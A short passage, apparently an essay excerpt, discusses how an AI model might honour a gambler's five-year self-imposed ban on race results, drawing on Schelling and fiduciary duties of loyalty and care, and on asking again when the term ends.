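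The gambler's instruction can't cover every case. He might ask for the result of a race because his daughter was riding in it. Schelling suggests that if people could have themselves locked up to quit smoking, someone should check what they were screaming about before ignoring them. The assistant can likewise ask the gambler why he wants the result. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the law handles similar gaps between clients and their lawyers or trustees. Because clients can't specify everything in advance, the professional owes them loyalty and care in whatever the contract leaves out. An assistant that earned commission from a bookmaker would fail in its loyalty to the gambler, and should have no part in deciding whether the gambler's ban still applies.

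When the five years end, the instruction lapses, and the assistant can ask whether he wants another term. It should ask once on a weekday morning and once on a Saturday night. If his answers differ, it could suggest a term of a few months, after which he would have to choose again.
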